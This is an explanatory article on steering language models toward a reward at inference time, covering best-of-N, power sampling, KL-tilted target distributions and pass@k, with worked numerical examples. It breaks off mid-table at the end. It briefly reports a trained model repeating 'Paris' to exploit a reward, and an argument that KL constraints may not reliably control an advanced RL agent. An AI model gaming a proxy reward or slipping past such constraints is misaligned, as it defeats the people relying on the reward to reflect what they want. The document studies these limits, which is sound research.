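# Steering a language model toward a reward with its own probabilities, without fine-tuning

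## What does it mean to steer a language model without training it?

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually improve a finished model by training it further, which changes the weights. Other methods leave the weights unchanged. They use extra computation while the model writes, drawing on its probabilities to find outputs that score well, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) survey these methods in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* and treat computation at the time of use as a way to improve quality, alongside larger training runs.

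The base model is the pretrained model whose weights stay fixed. The name is a little loose, because in some experiments the model has already had instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good replies. For example, Karan and Du (2025) tested three models in *Reasoning with Sampling*, including the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

### From tokens to whole texts

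A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives the probability of each token coming next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

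The probability of a complete continuation follows from the chain rule of probability. For a prompt z and a continuation x of three tokens,

p(x | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(x₂ | z, x₁) · p(x₃ | z, x₁, x₂),

and longer texts simply add factors. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the continuation has probability 0.36. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. For a whole continuation it is the sum over the tokens, here −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.69 = −1.02.

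A model is very unlikely to produce any particular long answer, even a good one. Karan and Du report that one of their base models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averages 600 tokens per answer on competition mathematics. If a 600-token solution has a typical probability of 0.9 per token, its log-probability is about −63, and the chance of drawing exactly that text is roughly 3.5 in 10²⁸. Sampling still works because many different texts count as correct, and the chance of drawing a correct answer is their combined probability.

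Temperature is the oldest way to alter what a model writes, and it takes the least computation. A program divides the logits by a number τ before turning them into probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalising. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting τ = 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1. At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged, and values above 1 flatten it. The adjustment works on one token at a time, without accounting for what is likely to follow.

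### How much of the model a method must see

Some methods need only finished texts from the model. The standard example is best-of-N, which draws N continuations, keeps the one with the highest reward, and works through any interface that returns an answer. Other methods need the log-probabilities of the tokens in a given text, to compare how likely two candidates are under the base model. The most demanding methods change the next-token distribution at every step, so they need all of it, or at least the few dozen most likely tokens and their probabilities. Methods that rewrite only the end of a text must also be able to restart the model from a chosen prefix.

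Steering a model with its own probabilities requires access to its next-token distributions. Welleck and colleagues observed in 2024 that commercial interfaces increasingly withheld these distributions, partly for security, and offered settings such as temperature instead. Anyone who can download a model's weights can compute the distributions directly, and Karan and Du use such open models in their experiments.

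### What counts as a reward

A reward is a number that scores a continuation, and it is seldom what people ultimately want. Welleck and colleagues distinguish how acceptable an output is to the user, a reward function that stands in for that acceptability, and a learned scoring function that may stand in for the reward. The number a program computes, the proxy reward, can therefore be two steps removed from the quality it is supposed to track.

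The most reliable rewards come from automatic checkers. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs generated code against unit tests, which are small trial inputs with known correct outputs. Even these checks make mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that a final-answer check passes a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

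When no checker exists, developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts a judgement, such as which of two texts a person prefers or whether a solution is correct. Training a reward model can take a lot of human work, even when the language model it scores never changes. Lightman and colleagues trained one kind of reward model on final results alone and another on the correctness of each step. The second kind used 800,000 labels that people attached to the steps of 75,000 solutions.

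The remaining source of reward is the base model's own log-probability for a continuation. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) describe using it as a form of self-improvement, since it needs no outside labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) drew 100 programs per problem from a model specialised in Python. A single draw solved 37.7% of the problems, picking the program with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and picking one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. The last figure is a ceiling, because the same tests were used to select and grade the programs. Likelihood recovered only a small part of the available gain. With a closely related model, ranking by the summed log-probability could do slightly worse than choosing at random, because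 every extra token can only lower the sum, which puts long programs at a disadvantage.

### Reinforcement learning fine-tuning

The established way to increase the reward a model earns is to change its weights. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) breaks the procedure into a base model, a reward function and a curated set of prompts. Steering a model at the time of use can keep the same base model and reward function without needing the training prompts.

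Maximising reward alone has a well-known defect. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and an original distribution p,

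KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) / p(x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The change of temperature in the three-token example moves the distribution by about 0.09 nats. A method that always returned one fixed text would sit at minus that text's log-probability, which for the 600-token solution means 63 nats. The divergence is not symmetric: swapping q and p generally gives a different number.

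Most of the comparisons use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the current model generates a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage, which applies to every token in it. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It also limits how far a single step can move any probability and includes the KL penalty. If one answer in a group of four is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the reward contributes nothing to the update, which is one reason the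 base model's ability matters so much.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO saves memory by omitting this network, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often draws far more samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

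Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks to determine the reward. The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which describes training a pretrained model to produce R1-Zero. The rewards came from rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

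### How researchers measure success

Four tests recur in this literature:

- MATH500 consists of 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues drew at random from the test portion of MATH, the collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 questions whose answers, according to its organiser, the MAA, are whole numbers from 0 to 999.
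- GPQA asks graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and researchers mostly use its 198-question "Diamond" subset.
- HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, contains 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each.

A test can grade one answer per problem or several. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem the chance that a random choice of k would include at least one of them:

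1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten samples of which two are correct, pass@3 comes to 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

A high pass@k at large k requires variety as well as skill, because repeating the same wrong answer a hundred times doesn't raise the score. Chen and colleagues found that one of their smaller models had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. Pass@k is somewhat suspect on multiple-choice questions, since enough varied guesses will eventually include the right option.

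### Proposing, guiding and scoring

Steering methods can use the base model's probabilities in quite different ways. Best-of-N uses them to generate candidates, then uses an outside reward to choose among them. Lightman and colleagues did this with a fixed generator and as many as 1,860 solutions per problem.

Reward-augmented decoding, one of the methods in the survey by Welleck and colleagues, guides a text while it is being generated. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens, scores the partial text that each would create, adds a multiple of that score to the token's logit, and samples the next token from the adjusted distribution. The base model's probabilities keep the text fluent, while the reward makes higher-scoring tokens more likely.

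Finally, a program can use the model's probabilities to score text. Chen and colleagues simply rank candidates by average log-probability. Karan and Du use a more elaborate method. They aim to sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole continuation to a power above 1 and renormalises. Their program repeatedly uses the base model to regenerate the end of a text, and accepts or rejects each new version largely by its likelihood under that same model.

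Only some of these methods avoid training entirely. Karan and Du's sampler needs no training, dataset or verifier, although they chose its power of 4 because it gave the best results on reasoning tasks. Other methods freeze the base model and train a helper. The inference-time policy adapter, for example, multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by those of a second language model trained with reinforcement learning.

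| Method | Job of the base model's probabilities | Access needed | Component that needs training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with an automatic checker | Propose | Finished texts | None |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | Propose | Finished texts | Reward model |
| Ranking by log-probability | Propose and score | Log-probabilities | None |
| Sampling from the power distribution | Propose and score | Log-probabilities, restart from a prefix | None |
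| Reward-augmented decoding | Guide | Top next-token probabilities | Usually a reward model for partial texts |
| Policy adapter | Guide | Full next-token distribution | Second language model |

The last column matters for any comparison with GRPO. If a method uses a reward model trained on 800,000 human labels, it has moved the training to a different network, and it is hard to claim that this saves work without counting the labels.

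Korbak and colleagues describe fine-tuning and steering as two approaches to the same problem. Both start from a target distribution, which specifies how probable each output should be. The target is usually the tilted distribution, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to approximate the target, while steering tries to sample from it directly. Either method can fail because the target is bad or because the method approximates a good target poorly, and these two problems need different fixes.

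### A toy case, and what is in dispute

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that a prompt has only four possible complete answers.

| Answer | Base probability | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | −1.90 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | −3.00 | 3 |

A single draw from the base model has an average reward of 0.75. The example is deliberately hard for any method that relies on likelihood, because the most likely answer is the worst and the least likely is the best. It also leaves out token structure, and a real model spreads its probability over far more texts than anyone could list.

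The most basic question is how few samples are enough to find an answer like D, and it also matters for training. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the final outcome, any post-training algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve significantly on the base model.

Researchers disagree more about whether steering can match RL fine-tuning. Karan and Du report single-answer accuracy close to GRPO's on mathematics and better than GRPO's on some other tasks. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduces their main conclusions. Talwar and colleagues accept that such samplers improve accuracy, but attribute most of the gain to picking out texts that the base model already makes likely, a simpler explanation than the power distribution. Karan and Du also argue, though this is disputed, that GRPO trades variety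 across repeated samples for single-answer accuracy, and that their sampler avoids this loss.

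## Which distribution should steered generation aim at?

Any steering method that involves chance has a distribution over texts, even if its designers never wrote one down. Korbak and colleagues made the case for aiming at the tilted distribution when writing about fine-tuning, but the mathematics does not depend on changing any weights.

### Maximising reward alone

Let p(x) be the base model's probability for a continuation x, q(x) its probability under some new distribution, and r(x) its reward. The prompt stays the same throughout, so the notation leaves it out. The expected reward is

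Σ q(x) · r(x),

which is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed its largest term. It reaches the maximum only when q puts all its probability on texts with the top reward. In the toy case, that means always answering D, for a reward of 3. Moving even 1% of the probability to C lowers the average to 2.99.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, the optimum would still be a model that repeats itself.

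When several texts tie for the top reward, many distributions maximize expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every distribution over correct answers earns an expected reward of 1, whether it repeats one solution or spreads over thousands. Training can still end in repetition, as shown by samples in the blog version of Korbak and colleagues' paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*. The model was trained with a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris", and it ended up writing "Paris" as often as it could, even though a single mention earned the full reward.

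### Adding a price for leaving the base model

With the KL penalty included, the quantity to maximise becomes

J(q) = Σ q(x) · r(x) − β · KL(q ‖ p).

The coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. To find the best q, write out the divergence and collect everything into one sum. Since r(x) equals β · log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · log [ q(x) / ( p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) ) ].

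This looks like a KL divergence, except that the expression under q(x) does not sum to 1. Its sum over all texts is

Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

and dividing by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted distribution:

π(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Now replace p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) with Z · π(x). The probabilities q(x) sum to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π).

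The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals π, so the tilted distribution π is the unique optimum. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising this divergence. The only technical condition, which Dymetman states, is that the reward has an upper bound, so that Z is finite. The divergence in the penalty measures how far q is from the base model p, while the one in the last formula measures how far q is from the target π.

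In the toy case with β = 1, the factors exp(r) for A to D are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004, which add up to Z ≈ 3.43. Dividing by Z gives tilted probabilities of 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293. The mean reward rises from 0.75 to 1.76, and the tilted distribution is 0.53 nats from the base model.

The penalised score is 1.76 − 0.53 = 1.23, which matches the formula's value, the logarithm of 3.43. The unchanged base model scores 0.75. Always answering D scores only 0.004, because the penalty of 2.996 nats nearly cancels the reward of 3.

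### What β controls

| Target | A | B | C | D | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.75 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 0.404 | 0.311 | 0.200 | 0.085 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| β = 1 | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.946 | 2.94 | 2.72 |
| β approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.00 |

A large β keeps the distribution nearly identical to the base model's, and a small one brings back the collapse. Each row in between is the best available tradeoff between reward and closeness to the base model. Dymetman shows that, of all distributions with a given mean reward, the tilted one is closest to the base model.

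Comparing two texts makes the effect of β clearer, because Z cancels:

π(x) / π(y) = [ p(x) / p(y) ] · exp[ (r(x) − r(y)) / β ].

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that common settings make the target itself lack variety. The odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with its lead in reward. Their project page gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. With that β, a lead of 0.01 in reward multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so one answer gets almost all the probability.

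If two texts have equal rewards, β drops out of the ratio and they keep their base proportions. Suppose two correct proofs have the same reward, and the base model writes one a hundred times as often as the other. The ratio stays a hundred to one under the target at every β, so increasing the weight on the reward doesn't make the rarer proof more likely relative to the other.

The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, while adding a constant to every reward leaves the target distribution unchanged.

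### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution as an application of Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (what one believed before) into a posterior (what one believes after seeing evidence). The base model is the prior over texts. The evidence is that the text is good, and exp(r(x)/β) is the probability of that evidence given text x. A probability can't exceed 1, so the derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. Subtracting the maximum reward from every reward satisfies this assumption without changing the target distribution.

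In the toy case at β = 1, the shifted rewards are −3, −2, −1 and 0, which give acceptance probabilities of 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 1. The sampler draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with the probability for its reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The kept answers follow the tilted distribution exactly. The sampler keeps about 17% of draws.

The Bayesian reading is literal when the reward is a log-probability. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive, then β = 1 gives the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, suggest building rewards this way by asking people how probable it is that an output has some property and using the logarithm of their answer.

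Most reward models can't be interpreted this way, and developers seldom set β to 1. Any other value raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, as if the same evidence had been observed 1/β times. A commenter on Hubinger and colleagues' post made this point and guessed that practice resembles updating on 50 copies of each training example. Setting β = 0.001 would correspond to 1,000 copies. The target distribution is still well defined, but it is hard to justify calling it what a reasonable observer would conclude from the evidence.

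Bayesian updates can also be chained. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes successive stages of training and prompting as layers, with the posterior from one stage serving as the prior for the next. Tilts multiply, so tilting twice at β = 1 gives the same distribution as tilting once at β = 0.5. An instruction-tuned base model has therefore already been tilted somewhat, and steering adds to that tilt.

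### Choosing the target and sampling from it

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution, which they call modelling, from sampling from it, which they call inference. RL fine-tuning with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference, which searches a limited family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here, the family consists of the distributions that the network's weights can express. Decoding methods correspond to sampling algorithms in statistics, which draw from the posterior without storing it.

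A decoding method may also have a target that nobody chose. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) describes each decoding algorithm as a map from the base model's distribution to a new one. A soft variant of best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution. Ordinary best-of-N leads to a different distribution, which depends on N and on how the reward ranks the texts, but not on the size of the gaps between rewards. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability, the tilted distribution is a power distribution, which is the target of Karan and Du's sampler.

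### Conditioning on a yes-or-no property

Some requirements have no degrees. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. The natural target sets the probability of every text containing a curse word to zero and rescales the rest:

p*(x) = p(x) / A for acceptable texts, and 0 for all others,

where A is the base model's total probability of producing an acceptable text. Acceptable texts keep their relative odds. Sampling from this filtered distribution takes no ingenuity: discard unacceptable drafts and try again.

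Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt this target for mathematical reasoning, with correctness as the property. Of all the distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the base model. The proof takes one line. On acceptable texts p(x) equals A · p*(x), so any q that produces only such texts satisfies

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) + log(1/A),

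and the smallest possible value, log(1/A), occurs at q = p*. If the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, the filtered distribution lies 2.3 nats away. Always returning the single 600-token solution from the previous section would cost 63 nats and earn the same reward of 1. The KL penalty thus supplies the preference that expected reward lacks.

Filtering is also the limit of tilting. With a 0/1 reward, the tilted distribution answers correctly with probability

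A · exp(1/β) / ( 1 − A + A · exp(1/β) ),

which approaches 1 as β shrinks. Dymetman recommends choosing this success rate directly and working back to β. A target of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and roughly 0.45 if it is right half the time. If it is already right 90% of the time, no tilt is necessary. Experiments that use the same β for strong and weak base models are therefore aiming at different success rates.

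Whether to tilt or filter depends mostly on what the reward measures. Hubinger and colleagues contrast two rewards for a camera image. One is 1 when a cat is in the frame, which corresponds to conditioning on a cat being there. The other scores how beautiful people find the picture, which corresponds to no obvious condition. A filter suits the first kind of reward if the check is reliable and the relative probabilities the base model gives to passing answers are acceptable.

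A filter wastes information when the size of the reward is meaningful. In the toy case, a filter that accepts rewards of 2 or more gives C a probability of 0.75 and D 0.25, for a mean reward of 2.25 at a distance of 1.61 nats from the base model. A tilted distribution at the same distance earns about 2.5, because it also raises D's probability relative to C's. But a filter depends only on whether a text's reward reaches the threshold, so it is the safer choice when a score ranks texts sensibly but its scale is arbitrary. For rewards that are only proxies, other options include quantilizers, which accept a fixed top fraction of the base model's outputs, and targets based on a chi-squared penalty instead of KL.

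Neither target gives extra weight to correct answers that the base model rarely writes. GX-Chen and colleagues add that weight by raising the reward of good but unlikely texts until all good texts are equally probable. If C and D both pass a check worth 1 point, but C is three times as likely under the base model, D's reward must rise to 1 + β · log 3. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that outcomes occur in proportion to their rewards. Both changes make sense for someone looking for varied solutions, but they lose some of the base model's information about which solutions are plausible, which is valuable when the checker makes mistakes.

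### When the weights cannot hold the target

The two kinds of inference can perform very differently on the same target, as the filtered distribution p* shows. A standard language model gives every text some probability, including wrong answers, to which p* gives zero probability. KL(q ‖ p*) is therefore infinite for every model q that training could produce, and Dymetman concludes that the usual objective can't target p* directly. The objective can only approach p* through ever smaller values of β.

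He shows what may happen as β shrinks, using a model small enough to compute exactly. It writes three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and an answer counts as correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle token, so it cannot represent the filtered distribution. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one sequence. Other settings of this model come much closer to the filtered distribution, but they produce more wrong answers, and at small β the objective gives correctness the most weight.

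Limited capacity only partly explains the collapse at small β. When Dymetman gave the model enough capacity to represent the target exactly, gradient descent from the base model still collapsed. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate β reduced the problem considerably.

Kruszewski and colleagues respond by changing the divergence. Swapping its arguments gives KL(p* ‖ q), which is finite and becomes large when the model gives correct answers too little probability, but minimizing it leaves more probability on wrong answers. They train with a family of divergences that ranges between the two. A program that filters drafts at the time of use avoids the issue because it doesn't have to fit p* into a set of weights, but it has to discard drafts on every prompt.

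### How well the Bayesian account holds up

The proof that RL fine-tuning is equivalent to Bayesian inference applies to a particular objective, which developers don't always use. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that the equivalence holds only with a KL penalty, which some recent work with verifiable rewards omits. Stopping training early also keeps a model near its starting point. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that this has much the same effect in practice, though they don't believe the formal result carries over.

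Researchers also disagree about collapse. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a departure from the theory, because a model that had reached the Bayesian posterior would not get stuck on one of several equally good answers, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues say the objective specifies it. The ratio formula resolves much of this disagreement. It shows that the target is concentrated when rewards are graded and β is small. When rewards are equal, the target keeps the base model's proportions, so if a trained model has less variety among correct answers than the filtered base model, the loss of variety comes from the approximation.

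Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not explain why the reward in an earlier experiment with human feedback rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The tilted distribution does behave this way close to the base model, where the gain in mean reward is approximately √(2 · variance of the reward · KL). For β = 4 in the toy case, this formula predicts a gain of 0.21, and the true gain is 0.22. This does not explain why a model partway through training should be near a tilted distribution.

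Readers of the blog post raised a more basic objection. One argued that the best output is not random, so a model should often converge on a single answer, and anyone who wants ten different answers should put variety into the reward. On this view, the KL penalty is a convenient hack. Another reader replied that feedback on complex tasks may never be fully trustworthy, so staying close to existing data is an important protection. Korbak and colleagues add that the single most likely output is often poor, and that a full distribution lets a user measure the model's uncertainty.

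For a mathematics problem with one right answer and a sound checker, the first reader has the stronger argument, because any correct solution will do. The case for keeping the distribution is stronger when the reward is unreliable or the user will draw many samples. It is also hard to put variety into the reward, because r(x) scores one text at a time and variety is a property of a set of texts.

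The authors made a larger concession about models that act in an environment, for example by querying a search engine and reading the results. The environment supplies part of the text, so the model can't simply sample complete texts from the right distribution. The authors accepted that one may want a decision-maker to take the single best action in each situation, and that the Bayesian view fits better when the goal is a source of knowledge.

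The account also depends heavily on the prior. In his thesis, Korbak defends closeness to human text as a safety constraint, arguing that nobody can be certain of having the right reward. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) challenge that defence in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They show that when the base model is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, a KL constraint no longer reliably controls an advanced RL agent, because the agent can behave badly while diverging only slightly from the base model.

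## How many samples does it take to find a good output?

A target distribution is useful only if a program can sample from it with a reasonable amount of computation. The simplest programs draw complete texts from the base model, and the computation they need depends mostly on how many they draw. If good outputs have a combined probability of p under the base model, finding one takes 1/p draws on average. In the toy case, D has probability 0.05, so finding it takes 20 draws on average. However, 36% of the time D doesn't appear in the first 20 draws, and a 95% chance of seeing it takes 59. When p is small, a 95% chance of finding a good output takes about 3/p draws.

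The same arithmetic limits what a failure proves. If 10,000 draws contain no correct answer, p could still be as high as about 0.0003.

### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any answer was correct. This measure is pass@k, although the paper calls it coverage, which has a different meaning later in this section.

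| Model | Test | Draws per problem | Solved with one draw | Solved with all draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests (competitive programming) | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 128 problems from MATH | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite (real software issues) | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |

The SWE-bench result beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which solved 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Some of the tiny Pythia model's correct answers on MATH may be lucky guesses, because only the final answer is checked and the model had 10,000 tries. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 draws, and Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code.

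Success rates in these experiments rise more slowly than the formula for a single problem would suggest. With k independent draws, the chance of failing on one problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this for individual problems in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, but the average over a whole test follows a power law in k because problems differ in difficulty. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), so nine draws leave 10% of the problems unsolved and 99 draws leave 1%. If every problem had p = 0.5, nine draws would leave only 0.2%.

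More generally, if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law requires this kind of tail. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law and uses it to calculate how many problems are solved with a given amount of sampling. Once the easy problems are solved, most additional samples go to problems the model almost never solves.

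All these figures assume that a program can recognise a correct answer. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer, the same increase in draws improved accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4% at best.

### The price of exact sampling

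Rejection sampling, the draw-and-discard procedure described earlier, follows the tilted distribution exactly. It accepts a text x with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The average acceptance probability is

Σ p(x) · exp((r(x) − r_max)/β) = Z · exp(−r_max/β),

so the expected number of draws is exp(r_max/β) / Z. In the toy case at β = 1, this is 20.09/3.43, or about 5.9.

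The number of draws needed is 1.7 at β = 4 and 18.9 at β = 0.25. It never exceeds 20, because it equals the factor by which the target raises the probability of the highest-scoring text, D, and D's probability can rise only from 0.05 to 1. A real language model's highest-scoring text may have a probability near 10⁻²⁸, which would put the limit near 10²⁸ draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of draws at about exp(r_max/β) when rewards start at zero. This is a worst case, which applies when high rewards are extremely rare. For the toy case at β = 0.25, the formula gives 163,000 draws.

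The method also requires r_max, which is obvious for an automatic checker but may not be for a reward model. In the toy case, setting r_max to 5 instead of 3 keeps the output exact but raises the number of draws at β = 1 to 43. Setting it too low would make some acceptance probabilities exceed 1, and capping them distorts the distribution. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that accepting or rejecting at every step of generation also becomes computationally infeasible as β shrinks.

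### What best-of-N does to the distribution

Best-of-N fixes the cost in advance. Its output scores no higher than x only if all N draws score no higher than x. Let F(x) be the chance that one draw scores at most r(x), and F⁻(x) the chance that it scores strictly less. If no two texts have the same reward, best-of-N returns x with probability

F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N.

For N = 4, the toy case gives probabilities of 0.5⁴ = 0.063 for A, 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347 for B, 0.405 for C and 0.185 for D. The mean reward is 1.71, and the distribution's KL divergence from the base model is 0.57 nats.

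Researchers have usually taken that distance from a formula, log N − (N−1)/N, which gives 0.64 here. The formula comes from ranking texts by percentile. If every text is very unlikely, a random draw has a percentile u spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of N percentiles has density N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the even distribution is then

log N + (N − 1) · (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

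because log u averages −1/N under the new density.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved that this is an upper bound on the divergence and disproved the common claim that it is exact. To see why it is an upper bound, we can treat each text as a block of percentiles whose width is the text's probability. Best-of-N changes the distribution of percentiles, but its output shows only which block the chosen percentile falls in. Grouping percentiles into blocks can reduce the difference between two distributions but can't increase it, so the divergence between the text distributions is at most the divergence between the percentile distributions.

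In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can move at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base model, however large N is, while the formula grows without limit and reaches 3.6 at N = 100. They show that the formula's error is at most 2N(N−1)δ when no output has a probability above δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long, varied answers at moderate N and poor for short ones. With a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already a loose bound at around 20 draws from an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Studies that used the formula have overstated how far best-of-N moves from the base model, which made the method's tradeoff between reward and distance look worse than it is.

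When a checker scores each output 0 or 1 and ties are broken at random, best-of-N can't go further than the model's distribution restricted to outputs that pass, however large N is.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the win rate, which is the chance that the best of N draws scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with ties counting half. Without ties, each of the N + 1 independent draws is equally likely to score highest, so the win rate is N/(N + 1). Ties can only lower this figure, so it is an upper bound. For N = 4 the bound is 80%, and the toy case reaches 77.6%. A win rate near 99% takes about 99 draws, and further draws can add only about one percentage point, even if much better texts exist.

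### Reward for each nat

The tilted distribution earns the highest mean reward possible at its distance from the base model, so it provides a standard for judging best-of-N.

| N | Probability of D | Mean reward | KL from base (nats) | log N − (N−1)/N | Highest possible reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
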